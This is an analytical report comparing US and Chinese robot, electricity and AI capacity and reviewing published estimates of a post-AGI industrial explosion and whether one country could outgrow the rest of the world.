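| Innovation leadership | United States, narrowly | Better robot AI and simulation, though China has recently filed five times as many humanoid patents |
| Industrial capacity | China | Larger factories, component suppliers and raw materials; the United States imports many parts |
| Market ecosystem | China | Far more robots in use; American investors have more money but prefer software |
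| Talent pipeline | China | About 100 new robotics degree programmes and returning experts; the United States still attracts the very best researchers |
| National leverage | China | A coordinated state strategy; the United States has none |

SCSP concludes that China holds a "decisive lead" in this field. The phrase here means a strong position in one industry, not the power to dominate the world that Bostrom had in mind. The assessment is reasonable on industrial capacity, where the IFR figures support it, but less convincing in the last two categories, which mostly measure effort. A government can have a strategy and waste the money, and new degree programmes won't produce experienced engineers for some years. SCSP also advocates a national robotics strategy for the United States, so it has a reason to emphasise that the country lacks one.

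SCSP argues that China's lead would reinforce itself, because mass deployment generates data, which leads to better robots and thus to more deployment. But if most of China's two million industrial robots are fixed and do one thing, as MERICS finds, their data mostly repeats the same few movements. Such data could help with maintenance and quality control, but would be much less useful for training robots to handle unfamiliar objects. The argument is stronger for humanoids and other flexible machines, of which China has far fewer.

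### Electricity, computing power and the use of AI

Factories and data centres both need electricity, and China generates far more of it than the United States. According to CSIS's *Hedged Bets on the U.S.-China AI Race*, China generated about 9,500 terawatt-hours in 2023, which was 31.7 percent of the world total and more than double American output. Most of this power is already in use, so the total overstates what China could devote to new robots or data centres. China has also recently started building more nuclear power plants than the rest of the world combined.

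The United States leads in AI itself. According to the *AI 2027* team's August 2026 estimates, China has about 12 percent of the world's AI computing power, and its best models are about four months or more behind the American ones. Google, Microsoft and Amazon also have more than half of the world market for cloud infrastructure, the business of renting out computing power. Chinese firms have been slow to adopt cloud services, which CSIS thinks makes it harder for them to introduce and upgrade AI on a large scale.

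One good release could erase a lead of a few months in AI models, but closing a gap of two million robots would take years. A software improvement, however, can reach every customer almost at once and could make existing robots more useful.

It is much less clear which country makes more use of AI. CSIS compares three surveys that give three different answers.

| Survey | China | United States |
|---|---|---|
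| SAS and Coleman Parkes, July 2024: organisations using generative AI | 83% | 65% |
| McKinsey, March 2025: organisations using AI | 56% (Greater China) | 57% (North America) |
| Microsoft, November 2025: working-age people using AI | 15.4% | 26.3% |

The surveys covered different groups and asked different questions, and an organisation can truthfully report using AI if only a few of its employees do. In the first survey, a smaller share of American than Chinese organisations used AI, but a slightly larger share had fully implemented it. The Microsoft figures show a larger share of people using AI in the United States, but they imply that China has more users, about 150 million compared with 58 million.

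The 83 percent figure looks especially overstated next to an official Chinese statistic. AI use among larger Chinese enterprises passed 30 percent only in the first half of 2026, according to industry ministry figures in Global Times' *China has over 400 humanoid robot models, surpassing half of global supply* (2026). The two numbers come from different samples, but it is not believable that use actually fell from 83 to 30 percent during two years of rapid adoption. All of these surveys are also old for a technology spreading so quickly.

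Even adoption is hard to attribute to one country. CSIS notes that a growing number of American companies run Chinese open-weight models, which anyone can download and use. Airbnb, for instance, uses Alibaba's Qwen for customer service. A survey would count this as American use of AI, although the model is Chinese.

### Output per worker

China is the world's largest manufacturer, but its factories need far more people than America's. IFR's data imply that China has more than nine times as many manufacturing workers. Even if its manufacturing output were worth twice as much as America's at market prices, which is probably too generous to China, its output per worker would be only roughly a fifth of America's. China also has five times as many robots, but they can't make up for the difference, partly because robots are only one kind of machinery and partly because American industry concentrates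 on more expensive products.

Low prices also reduce the value of what a Chinese worker produces. CSIS reports that total profits in China's electric vehicle industry fell 33 percent between 2017 and 2024, as firms supported by local governments competed fiercely. If a Chinese factory sells a car for half the price of a similar American one, and its workers each build as many cars as American workers do, they look half as productive when economists measure output in dollars. Comparisons by value therefore understate China's physical production.

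National statistics can't yet show how much AI or robots have raised productivity in either country. A rise in output per hour could also come from a business recovery, ordinary new machinery or workers moving to better-paid industries. Economists have to infer the cause by comparing firms or industries, and an effect confined to a few of them will barely move a national average.

AI spending is much easier to find. CSIS notes that American GDP growth in the first half of 2025 would have been 0.1 percent without spending on information-processing equipment and software. That is evidence of a construction boom, not of higher productivity, because building and equipping a data centre adds to GDP whether or not its AI ever helps anyone produce more. The figure also overstates how much the economy depended on the boom, because the United States imports much of the equipment and statisticians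 subtract imports when they calculate GDP.

### Who leads on what

China leads in most of what a country needs to make physical goods in large numbers, and the United States leads in AI and in output per worker. China's leads in industrial robots and electricity are the best documented. The American lead in AI models is short, and the evidence on AI use doesn't favour either country.

| Measure | China | United States | Ahead | Source |
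|---|---|---|---|---|
| Industrial robots at work, 2024 | 2,027,190 | 393,700 | China | IFR and IFR |
| Industrial robots installed, 2025 | 354,000 | Almost 38,500 | China | IFR |
| Robots per 10,000 manufacturing employees, 2025 | 193 | 323 | United States | Evertiq, from IFR data |
| Share of world humanoid shipments, first half of 2026 | 78 to 97% | Part of the remainder | China | TechNode and Liao |
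| Robot AI and simulation | Behind, and closing the gap | Narrow lead | United States | SCSP |
| Electricity generated, 2023 | About 9,500 terawatt-hours | Less than half of China's | China | CSIS |
| Share of world AI computing power, 2026 | About 12% | Much larger | United States | Authors of *AI 2027* |
| Best AI models, August 2026 | About four months behind, or more | At the frontier | United States | Authors of *AI 2027* |
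| Use of AI, 2024 to 2025 | Ahead in one survey | Ahead in another | Unclear | CSIS |
| Manufacturing output per worker | Perhaps a fifth of the American level, or less | Several times higher | United States | Calculation from IFR data |

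## How could AI and robots speed up physical production?

An industrial explosion is the accelerating growth in physical production that might follow if robots could do all the work in factories, including building more robots and more factories. This is not happening yet. The number of industrial robots worldwide most recently took about six years to double, and people still run the factories that make them.

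In *The Industrial Explosion*, a rough research note published by Forethought, Davidson and Hadshar (2025) divide the acceleration of physical production into three stages. They expect it to start only after AI has begun to speed up its own development, because there is far more digital data about office work than about physical work, and software doesn't have to cope with friction, dirt or broken parts.

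### AI directing human workers

Robots hardly matter at first. Manual workers carry phones with cameras and microphones, and AI watches what they do, advises each of them in real time and reorganises the whole factory. Davidson and Hadshar multiply three gains:

- Workers come close to the best of today's workers, which doubles output.
- Firms become as well run as today's top firms, which triples it.
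- Office workers who have lost their jobs to AI take up manual work, which doubles it again.

Multiplying the factors gives 12, rounded to "about 10X". The evidence given for the first two factors is that the best workers in a firm produce 1.5 to 2 times as much as the average worker, and that a firm two standard deviations above the mean is 1.7 to 3.7 times as productive as the average firm.

This estimate is probably too high. Some firms do well because they hire good workers, so the first two gains overlap. Twice as many people using the same machines won't make twice as many goods, and tenfold output would need far more steel and electricity. In the third part of his series *The AI Industrial Explosion* (2026), Damon Binder, a researcher at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, expects much less from better management. He cites American data in which a plant at the 90th percentile of productivity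 produces about 50 percent more than the average plant from the same inputs, and attributes only about a third of the spread between plants to things AI could fix. On those figures, better management would raise output by well under 50 percent.

### Robot factories that build robots

There is a limit to how efficiently people can work, so further growth would require machines that replace them. Automated mines, factories and construction machines would together make everything in their network, although no single robot would copy itself. Davidson and Hadshar measure how fast such a network would grow by the robot doubling time, which is how long the number of working robots takes to double. They estimate that doubling would take about a year at first, assuming today's physical technology and plentiful AI to control it.

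Davidson and Hadshar reach this figure in two ways. The first compares what factories produce with what they are worth. American manufacturers added about $2.6 trillion of value in 2022, using $5.4 trillion of buildings and equipment. If all of that output had been new buildings and equipment, the stock would have doubled in about two years. The calculation ignores wages, which are roughly half of costs, but they think running factories day and night would more than make up for this. They also suppose that AI management could cut the time by a factor of two to four, to a year or less.

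Davidson and Hadshar's other method is to estimate how soon a humanoid robot would pay for itself. An American manual worker earns about $40,000 a year. A robot that works three times the hours at twice the speed would do $240,000 worth of work a year, so one that cost $100,000 would pay for itself in five months. But that price applies only if the robot's makers can use existing factories. Rapid growth would require new ones, and building them in a few weeks would be extremely expensive. They therefore raise the estimate to between one and two years, then halve it because AI would replace the engineers and managers whose pay might account for half the cost.

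They trust this second method less, and their estimates from it are inconsistent. The main text gives a doubling time of about a year, while the appendix ends with "on the order of a few years". Over five years, doubling every year would multiply the number of robots by 32, while doubling every three years would roughly triple it.

The number of robots could also double faster over time, because manufacturers usually find cheaper ways to make a product as they make more of it. If robots cost half as much to build, the same factories can build them twice as fast. Davidson and Hadshar have no trustworthy data on how quickly robot costs fall, so they use data from other industries and guess that the number of robots would double between one and five times before the growth rate doubled. Their figure for the whole economy is three doublings. With that figure and an initial doubling time of one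 year, the first three doublings would take three years, the next three 18 months and the next three nine months. After five and a quarter years there would be 512 times as many robots, compared with 38 times as many without any learning. This superexponential growth can't continue indefinitely, because the number of robots would become infinite by the end of the sixth year.

### Nanotechnology

The last stage is by far the most speculative. Small things are quicker to build than large ones, so Davidson and Hadshar expect designers to keep shrinking their machines until atomic-scale devices can assemble almost anything. Nobody has built such a device. As evidence that one could copy itself quickly, they point out that in good conditions a fruit fly population can double in days and a rat population in about six weeks. They infer that robot populations might eventually double in days or weeks.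 But these examples show only that fast copying is possible, not that the copies could build a steel mill. Davidson and Hadshar also admit that fruit flies may be too simple to be a useful comparison.

### Estimates from input-output tables

Dividing the value of manufacturing output by the value of factories treats every product as a possible part of a new factory, but many factories make things like breakfast cereal. The first part of Binder's series avoids this problem by using input-output tables, which record what each industry buys from every other. The economist Wassily Leontief developed the method in the 1930s, and the mathematician John von Neumann worked out how to calculate the fastest rate at which an economy described by such tables can grow.

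A hypothetical economy has two industries, steel and machines. Robots count as machines, and nobody needs to work. A machine in a steel mill makes six tonnes of steel a year. A machine in a machine factory makes two new machines a year, each from three tonnes of steel. If the economy has 100 machines, it grows fastest with half in each industry. The mills then produce 300 tonnes, exactly enough for 100 new machines, and the economy doubles in a year. With 30 machines in the mills and 70 in the factories, there is only enough steel for 60 new machines.

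Binder makes the same calculation for nearly 400 American industries, using tables for 2017 and data on how much equipment each industry owns and how fast it wears out. He assumes full automation but no other new technology. The table shows his results for plants that run around the clock except for maintenance.

| What the calculation includes | Doubling time |
|---|---|
| Free labour | 10 months |
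| Also the cost of robots and computing | 11 months |
| Also higher mining and energy costs | 12 months |
| Also construction and delivery delays | 14 months |
| Also consumption by people | 26 months |

Binder assumes that a robot body costs $30,000. In a later article, *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026), he writes that even a tenfold increase in the cost of robots and chips would make no significant difference, but his own tables show that it would lengthen the doubling time from 1.2 years to 2.1 at today's operating hours.

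All these figures assume an economy that already has the right mix of industries, which no country has. In the invented economy, suppose that 90 of the 100 machines make consumer goods and can't do anything else. The other ten double every year, to 20, 40, 80 and then 160. The total number of machines doesn't pass 200 until the fourth year, but it passes 400 in the fifth. Binder finds a similar pattern for the United States in the second part of his series. Energy output, his best proxy for the size of the economy, takes about four years to double at today's operating hours, then about two years to double again. Robots increase from almost none to tens of millions within the first few years.

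The estimates by Binder and by Davidson and Hadshar are not independent, so their agreement does little to confirm them. Davidson and Hadshar credit Binder and a colleague with suggesting their first method, and Binder thanks Davidson for comments. Both estimates depend mainly on how much American industry produces from its existing equipment.

Neither estimate covers China. In a reply to a reader of the first part, Binder says he could not find reliable Chinese data but would expect somewhat faster growth there because production uses more labour. In an automated economy, labour would be cheap and machinery would be the limiting factor, so a factory that uses many workers and little equipment could replace its workers with robots and expand faster. For the same reason, Binder finds that the American economy of 1947 could have copied itself more than twice as fast as today's. He gets a doubling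 time of four to eight months by combining old methods with cheaper, shorter-lived equipment and removing things like offices and canteens.

### What different doubling times would mean for the two countries

China had 5.15 times as many industrial robots as the United States in 2024. At the 2025 pace, and if no robots wore out, China's stock would double in about four years and the US stock in about seven, so the gap is widening. If American AI became good enough to double the US stock every year while China's doubled every two years, the United States would catch up in about five years.

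| Years after 2024 | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.39 million | 2.03 million |
| 1 | 0.79 million | 2.87 million |
| 2 | 1.57 million | 4.05 million |
| 3 | 3.15 million | 5.73 million |
| 4 | 6.30 million | 8.11 million |
| 5 | 12.60 million | 11.47 million |

The ratio of Chinese to American robots halves every two years, so the United States catches up after 2 × log₂(5.15), or about 4.7 years, when each country has roughly 10.4 million robots. If China had the faster doubling time instead, it would have more than 26 times as many robots as the United States by then.

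This example assumes the faster growth can start immediately. To double its stock in the first year, the United States would have to install about 394,000 robots, ten times as many as it installed in 2025 and about two thirds of what the whole world installed. It would need foreign suppliers, many of them Chinese or dependent on Chinese parts. The example also doesn't account for robots wearing out, treats every robot as equally useful, and assumes China can't copy whatever made American production faster. Most importantly, it starts with today's industrial robots, most of which repeat one task and couldn't build a factory.

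### Hands, chips, minerals and power

The Carnegie Endowment (2025) describes a team of humanoid robots made by the Chinese company UBTech that lifted boxes, assembled car parts and checked quality at a Zeekr electric car factory in March 2025. It was the first publicly known case of humanoids working as a coordinated team on a range of tasks in a real factory. Rui (2026), in *China's Humanoid Robots Aren't Ready*, was less impressed by the industry's progress after two tours of Chinese companies in April 2026. The best robots balanced well but were much weaker at handling objects and acting without a script. One robot had learned to cartwheel from videos with less than ten hours of computing, whereas each factory task took 200 to 300 hours of human demonstration, much of it unusable.

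Binder thinks that good enough AI would solve most of this. Remotely operated arms have handled radioactive material since the 1940s, and amputees weld and farm with simple metal hooks, so a skilled controller can do a lot with a crude hand. This is a good argument that the work is possible, but it doesn't show that it would be cheap. His estimate that a robot would pay for itself in six weeks assumes that it works almost nonstop, but a robot that often drops things needs a person nearby. Rui saw a dexterous robotic hand on sale for $85,000, nearly three times Binder's price for an entire body, though mass production would presumably lower the price. She expects factories to use these hands first on ordinary industrial arms.

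The supply of advanced chips could limit production more than the supply of robot bodies. One of Binder's readers argued that chipmaking is so complex, and its equipment takes so long to build, that extra spending might not speed it up enough. Binder replied that chips make up a small part of the equipment an automated economy needs, but he admitted that his broad industry categories might hide a bottleneck. His answer isn't fully convincing, because a shortage of even a cheap part can stop production.

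Minerals look less restrictive. Binder finds that even a large rise in mining costs would slow growth only slightly, because mining is about 1 percent of output. Copper is the main worry among common metals, since the average grade of mined ore has fallen from about 2 percent to 0.5 percent since 1900, but aluminium can replace copper in most electrical uses. Oil would run short once the economy had grown about fourfold. Davidson and Hadshar go further and claim that resource shortages have never capped economic growth. A commenter on *The Industrial Explosion* objected that people spent most of history at the limit of what their land could support.

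Who controls a mineral matters more to the rivalry than how much of it exists. Dysprosium, a metal used in magnets for motors that run hot, comes mainly from southern China and Myanmar, but Binder's calculation treats the United States as a closed economy that can make everything it needs.

Electricity is the slowest of the major inputs to expand. The fourth part of Binder's series estimates that today's solar power plants take about 1.6 years to produce enough to replace themselves, counting everything needed to build them. An economy that switched from fossil fuels to solar power and batteries would take about a year and a half to double, even with plants running around the clock. Binder also sketches flimsy panels, designed to last one year, that might generate the energy used to make them within days, but some of the components aren't yet in large-scale production. China generates more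 than twice as much electricity as the United States, so it would start with an advantage in this input.

Permits and construction time would slow growth but not stop it. Tesla built its Shanghai factory in 168 days, though most factories take one to two years. In Binder's model, even a construction time of about four years would lengthen the doubling time only from 11 months to 17. His faster estimates assume that AGI eliminates regulatory delay entirely, which is hard to justify. AI could fill in the forms, but a government would still have to approve them. Binder replies that if one place refuses, the factories will go to another.

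### Tasks that stay human

Many economists expect much slower growth because some necessary jobs may still need people. In *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, the Stanford economists Jones and Tonetti (2026) call these jobs "weak links". An economy with unlimited AI would still depend on whatever AI can't do, just as a car factory with unlimited engines would still need tyres. They calculate that if AI did all cognitive work, worth about a third of GDP, infinitely well and at no cost, output would rise by only 18 percent.

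That calculation assumes that displaced office workers stay idle, while Binder's answer assumes that they find other work. If people still have to do one task in 20, everyone who used to do the other 19 can switch to it, so production could grow 20-fold before workers ran short. The mathematics is sound, but people would have to be able to learn the remaining jobs. Jones and Tonetti's examples include rewiring a renovated building and caring for a patient with dementia at night, which few accountants could learn to do within a month. However, dementia care matters much less for a country that mainly wants to build weapons and factories.

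Jones and Tonetti expect automation to generate ideas that lead to more automation over time. If AI follows historical patterns, annual growth reaches only 2.5 percent by 2075. If machines throughout the economy improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, growth approaches 10 percent by 2040. It then becomes explosive by about 2060 if machines eventually take over every task.

Other estimates are lower. Jones and Tonetti cite Daron Acemoglu's 2024 estimate that AI would add less than 0.1 percentage points a year to productivity growth over a decade. Binder objects that this essentially assumes AI will keep its 2023 abilities, and progress since then has strengthened the objection. A RAND simulation suggests that AI agents could add 3.8 percentage points to growth between 2025 and 2045, which would be extraordinary for a rich country but far slower than doubling every year.

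Much of this disagreement is about technology, not economics. Growth also explodes in Jones and Tonetti's model once the last human task disappears. Binder assumes full automation and calculates the consequences, but he acknowledges that it may never happen. An EA Forum user who reposted Moorhouse's *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026), a podcast interview with Binder, fairly commented that Binder's work shows that an industrial explosion is possible but gives very little indication of how likely it is.

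### How much AI research AI already does

Automation has gone furthest in software, but that progress doesn't show that robots are close to running a factory. Binder wrote in August 2026 that researchers at the leading AI companies had largely stopped writing their own code. Anthropic's model Claude helped him with his series, including the design of the short-lived solar panels, but he tried and failed to automate his whole job. Coding is only part of AI research, and people still choose many of the questions and judge the answers.

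AI that improves itself could affect factories indirectly if it soon becomes good enough to control robots. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025) describe three feedback loops in *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*: AI writes better AI software, designs better chips, or builds more chips with the help of robots. They expect the software loop to come first because a new model takes about three months to train, while a new chip factory takes years to build. Leaving aside obstacles such as regulation and war, they give the software loop alone about a 50 percent chance of being strong enough to keep accelerating, and all three together about 90 percent. These estimates are judgements based on patchy data about past research.

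### Would the leader in AI or the leader in factories gain more?

Davidson and colleagues think that who gains power from an intelligence explosion depends on which feedback loops drive it. If better software is enough, the explosion would most likely start in the United States and concentrate power among the owners of chips and algorithms. If it also requires robots and new chip factories, they expect China and the Gulf states to play a larger part because of their industry and looser regulation. A Forethought podcast raises the possibility that authoritarian states could lose the race to AGI and still become the dominant industrial powers.

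If production doubles once a year, a short lead in AI adds little to production. A four-month head start, roughly China's lag on a combined index of AI benchmarks in August 2026, would give the United States only 26 percent more production than if it had started at the same time as China. The United States would need a head start of almost two and a half years to make up for China's fivefold lead in robots.

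China also has more of the industries that explosive growth would need. In Binder's fastest-growing version of the American economy, machinery's share of output is 16 times what it is today, and primary metals' share is 11 times. As the world's largest manufacturer, China probably starts closer to that mix and could skip part of the slow first doubling. AI that directs human workers would also have more people to direct in China, which has about nine times as many factory workers as the United States.

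But those factories would also need computing power. Binder uses a middle estimate of the computing power needed to match a human brain, which implies that one server with eight AI chips could replace about 130 workers. At that rate, China could replace all its manufacturing workers with fewer than a million such servers, plus the robots. However, plausible estimates of the computing power needed span a factor of 10,000. Near the low end, China would need so few chips that its factories would give it the advantage. Near the high end, computing power would be the scarcest input, and the United States has far more of it.

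## Could the leading country outgrow the rest, or would others catch up?

A country could outgrow the rest of the world only if its growth kept accelerating, if it and its partners produced more than half of world output, and if they could stop other countries from copying their technology. The last condition looks hardest to meet. Countries have caught up with industrial leaders by adopting their inventions, but they usually needed decades. If the leader grew very fast, they might not have that long.

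### How accelerating growth widens a lead

Tom Davidson argues in an essay for Forethought that AGI could end the ordinary pattern in which economies growing at the same percentage rate keep their relative size. If machines also did the physical work, an economy could spend its output on chips and robots, which would serve as additional labour and produce more output to reinvest in the same way.

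In *Could advanced AI drive explosive economic growth?* (2021), Davidson points out that the growth of world output sped up greatly over the last 10,000 years, although output per person in the leading economies has grown at a constant rate for the past 150. A common explanation is that more people had more ideas, which improved technology, and better technology then fed more people. On this account, the loop ended when richer families began to have fewer children. Robots would restore it, because a richer economy could build more of them.

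Davidson illustrates accelerating growth with a formula:

Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − k·Y₀·t)

Y₀ is starting output, t is the number of years since the start, and k is a constant. The growth rate equals k times current output, so an economy twice as large grows at twice the rate. With output in trillions of dollars and k = 0.001, an economy that produces $30 trillion a year, roughly like the United States, starts out growing at 3 percent a year, while one that produces $20 trillion, roughly like China, starts out at 2 percent.

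| Year | Leader's output ($ trillion) | Follower's output ($ trillion) | Ratio | Growth rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30 | 20 | 1.5 | 3% and 2% |
| 20 | 75 | 33 | 2.25 | 7.5% and 3.3% |
| 25 | 120 | 40 | 3 | 12% and 4% |
| 30 | 300 | 50 | 6 | 30% and 5% |
| 33 | 3,000 | 59 | 51 | 300% and 5.9% |

The ratio of the leader's output to the follower's takes 25 years to double from 1.5 to 3 and only five more to double again. But because both economies move along the same curve, the follower always reaches a given level of output 16 years and eight months after the leader.

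The formula can't hold indefinitely, because its denominator reaches zero four months into the leader's 34th year, making output infinite. Long before that, the economy would run short of something that machines can't make more of. According to a technical note from Coefficient Giving, Binder's employer, possible limits include land, energy and materials, and the size of a takeoff also depends on how much people invest and how fast machines wear out. If both economies in the example hit a ceiling at $300 trillion, the leader would get there in year 30 and the follower in year 47, closing the sixfold gap. A lead of this kind is therefore temporary unless the leader makes use of it before the follower catches up.

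The formula also makes size the only cause of growth, which is wrong today because China's economy is smaller than America's at market exchange rates but grows faster. Davidson's argument applies only once machines supply most of the labour.

A footnote to Forethought's essay helps show how fast growth would have to become. At 3 percent growth, an economy 50 percent larger than its rival is about 14 years ahead. If both economies then accelerate along the same path, that 14-year lead contains more and more doublings.

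| Output doubles every | A 14-year lead makes the leader |
|---|---|
| 23 years (3 percent growth) | 1.5 times as large |
| 12 years | 2.2 times as large |
| 5 years | 7 times as large |
| 2 years | 128 times as large |

The leader would have more than 99 percent of the two countries' combined output only in the last row. The second row roughly matches RAND's simulation, assuming the 3.8 percentage points that AI agents add to growth come on top of ordinary growth of 2 percent. Such growth would be exceptional, but the rival would still have almost a third of the combined output.

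### Trade and the need for a majority

Davidson then considers four objections, starting with trade. In his model, larger countries grow faster because each country's growth depends on its own output. When countries trade, their growth also depends on each other's output, so the relevant unit is the trading bloc. The United States produces about a quarter of world output. If it tried to grow without trading, the other countries could trade among themselves and outgrow it. It also couldn't negotiate a majority of world output, because its share would shrink without a deal.

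He replies that a country or bloc with more than half of world output would be in the opposite position, and that the AI leader might get there. Britain's share of world output rose eightfold during the Industrial Revolution. If American output rose eightfold relative to the rest of the world's, the ratio between them would go from 1:3 to 8:3, giving the United States nearly three quarters of the total. The same relative rise would take China from about a fifth of world output to two thirds. Davidson thinks China is more likely to achieve this if superintelligence requires an enormous industrial build-out.

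Britain's rise shows that a new technology can change a country's rank very quickly by historical standards, but not that one country can outproduce all the others combined. Britain started from a small share of world output, which is far easier to multiply, and even at its height it produced nowhere near half.

### The cost of breaking off trade

No country can make everything it needs. If the United States stopped trading, it would have to rediscover the know-how of ASML, the Dutch company whose machines print the circuits on advanced chips, before it could expand its output of those chips. Davidson replies that the loss might be worth it. If a sudden break cut output everywhere by two thirds, a country that had produced more than half of world output would still do so, and would then pull away. The leading country might also withdraw from trade gradually, or use the threat of withdrawing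 to get a deal that let it outgrow the others anyway.

This reply assumes that every country loses the same share of its output. But a leader with 60 percent of world output might depend heavily on foreign parts. If the break cut its output by three quarters and everyone else's by half, its output would fall from 60 units to 15 while theirs fell from 40 to 20, and it would lose its majority.

An economy that doubles every year would recover from a two-thirds loss in about 19 months, compared with about 37 years at 3 percent growth. A government could therefore regard the loss as small only after explosive growth had begun. Until then, it would still need its rivals' minerals, machines and parts.

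### Copying

RAND's study of AGI competition describes two opposing views of how long a lead would last. In one, AGI spreads as earlier technologies did, so rivals eventually catch up and only the speed is uncertain. In the other, AGI differs enough from those technologies that a leader might stay ahead permanently.

Davidson considers technological diffusion the strongest of the four objections, because so many ordinary activities spread technology. When OpenAI announced o1, a model that reasons at length before answering, it published a graph showing how results improved with more computing power. He thinks the graph alone made it much easier for others to build similar systems. Foreign developers can train their models on the answers of any AI a company sells access to, and foreign engineers can take apart any robot or chip they can buy.

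The leader's own companies would also profit from helping other countries catch up. When an American company sells a German one a better robot, both gain, and German engineers learn how to build the next one. The sale makes the United States richer but reduces its future share of world output. A government that wanted to outgrow the rest of the world would have to ban many such sales, accept lower incomes at home, and perhaps lose the customers to Chinese AI companies. Excluding friendly democracies from trade would also offend many Americans.

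If American AI systems directed German factories, competition among AI companies would affect who got the money. A single American company that controlled the best AI could charge monopoly prices and keep most of the gains. If several companies competed, the factory owners might keep most of them. In both cases the new machines would be in Germany, where others could study them and the German government could tax them.

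Davidson sees two ways for a leader to overcome these obstacles. A small group might seize power and run the government and the economy through obedient AI, which would let it block any sale it wanted to. Or the United States and its allies might try to outgrow authoritarian countries by extending their existing controls on AI chips to AGI. He adds that a Chinese-led bloc could do the same. He thinks the second route is more likely, but says he doesn't know how strong diffusion would be after AGI or how hard governments would try to stop it.

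A single company would have less trouble than a country, since it can decide not to sell. Davidson thinks it unlikely but surprisingly plausible that a company could outgrow the world. If it started with $1 trillion of machines and buildings, it would have to double them every month for nine months to pass the $400 trillion that he estimates the rest of the world owns.

### Kokotajlo's dissent

Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author of *AI 2027*, disagreed in the comments on the essay. He argued that people copy technology at a human pace. If AI made a country's technology advance 100 times as fast as normal, a six-month lead would equal 50 years of ordinary progress. A product would be obsolete by the time foreign engineers had taken it apart and learned to make it. Theft would also get harder, because no human employees would know the important secrets and spies would have nobody to recruit.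 He concluded that even a small country could outgrow the rest of the world with a head start of years, or perhaps months, if nobody attacked or blockaded it.

Davidson objected that copying should speed up as much as inventing, since an engineer who copies starts with more clues. Kokotajlo, however, had in mind a leader with superintelligence and rivals without it, while Davidson assumed that the rivals would have AI almost as good, or could rent the leader's. Davidson then partly conceded the point. He estimated that in a very fast software explosion, a six-month lead might be equivalent to having 1,000 times as many researchers, each thinking four times as fast, so Germany might well fail to keep up using Chinese AI that was six months old.

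The remaining dispute is over how quickly factories can multiply. Davidson expects rivals to get equally good AI once software stops improving so fast, and they could still catch up if the build-out of robots and factories had years to run. Kokotajlo expects the leader to have most of the world's useful industry by the time rivals' AI is as good. To go from a quarter of world output to a majority in six months, the United States would have to double its output about every four months, even if no other country's output grew, and China would have to double its output every three. Davidson and Hadshar estimated a doubling time of about a year for the first robot factories, and at that speed a six-month lead adds only 41 percent to output. Kokotajlo's conclusion therefore requires machines that copy themselves at least three times as fast, which he thinks superintelligence could design.

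They also disagree about whether companies such as ASML could resist the leader. Davidson thinks ASML could refuse a bad offer from the leader, wait six months and work with the runner-up. Kokotajlo thinks the leader could buy the company, hack it, or hire away its staff and suppliers. Davidson considers sabotage the best argument on Kokotajlo's side, because a leader that wrecked its rivals' AI projects for years would leave ASML with nobody else to sell to.

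Kokotajlo (2019), in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, argued from historical cases that one project could win a decisive advantage even if AI improved gradually. He later decided that the argument contained a big mistake, and revised it in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*. There he explains that nobody won such an advantage in the Industrial Revolution because spies and imitators had decades to steal ideas from a whole economy, whereas an AI company could keep its ideas inside one organisation for the few months or years that mattered. He acknowledges that a project that doesn't sell its inventions loses income and may fall behind one that does.

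### Later splits and resources in space

The last objection is that a winning bloc could itself split. If 51 of 100 equal partners can outgrow the other 49, then 26 of the 51 can later do the same to the remaining 25. Countries that foresee this might prefer that nobody start. Davidson replies that the members might take the risk, as coup plotters do, or use AI to make binding promises. He is more persuaded that a shared ideology could hold a bloc together, and that a single country has a government to stop half of its economy from breaking away. The point about government is convincing, but it helps only a country that has a majority by itself, and a coalition would have to rely on trust.

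A country might also get ahead by seizing resources in space that nobody owns. Less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the Earth, so whoever captured the rest would have a far larger economy. If countries claimed these resources in proportion to their output, their relative sizes wouldn't change, but a temporary lead could become permanent. A leader with 90 percent of world output when expansion into space began might keep that share for good, rather than losing it as others caught up once technology stopped improving. Davidson leaves open whether the first to arrive could take nearly everything. This is all well beyond present technology, and any rival with missiles would have strong reasons to oppose it.

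### What happened in earlier industrial revolutions

Most economies grew at similarly slow rates for centuries, until the Industrial Revolution sent a few countries ahead of the rest. Historians call this the Great Divergence. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Great Divergence* (2026), the White House's Council of Economic Advisers considers whether AI could cause a second one, and finds the United States ahead on most measures of AI investment, performance and use. American companies attracted $109 billion of private AI investment in 2024 and Chinese companies $9 billion, although the Chinese government was expected to spend about $56 billion on AI in 2025. The United States also had about 74 percent of the computing capacity in a sample of large AI clusters in May 2025, but the sample covered 10 to 20 percent of the world total.

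These figures show only a head start for the leading country. The growth estimates the council collects range from about 1 to 45 percent of extra GDP, mostly over ten years. A rival that got the same benefit a few years later would fall only slightly behind. The council also estimates that the information technology revolution added about 14 percent to American GDP, yet it describes the past 25 years as a "great convergence" in which many developing countries grew faster than rich ones.

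The exception among the estimates is the economist Robin Hanson's 2001 calculation that the economy would grow by 45 percent a year if AI could do every human task. At that rate, output would double in just under two years, about as fast as Davidson's argument requires. But the council leaves AGI out of its analysis, so its evidence neither supports nor refutes that argument. The council also advises a president who has promised to win the AI race, and its report ends by praising his policies.

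The original Great Divergence lasted longest where new technology arrived late or spread slowly. Coefficient Giving's *The Staggering Welfare Consequences of Catch-Up Growth After AI* (2026) notes that income per person in Mali was about a fifth of Britain's in 1800 and is about a twenty-fifth today. But Britain lost its lead over the countries that industrialised after it, and the United States overtook it within about a century.

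In Stanford HAI's interview *What Previous Industrial Revolutions Can Reveal about the U.S.-China Race for AI* (2022), the political scientist Jeffrey Ding argues that a country's rise depends more on how widely it adopts general-purpose technologies, meaning those useful in many industries, than on being first in a few important industries. He rejects the usual explanation, which credits being first.

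His British example is Henry Cort's method of making cheap wrought iron, developed in the late 1700s. Iron goods were never a large share of British exports and didn't bring in large monopoly profits. The method started to affect growth only around 1815, after it had led to precision machining and iron machinery in many other trades. This case shows that invention alone was not enough, but since Britain did invent the method, it doesn't show that invention was unimportant.

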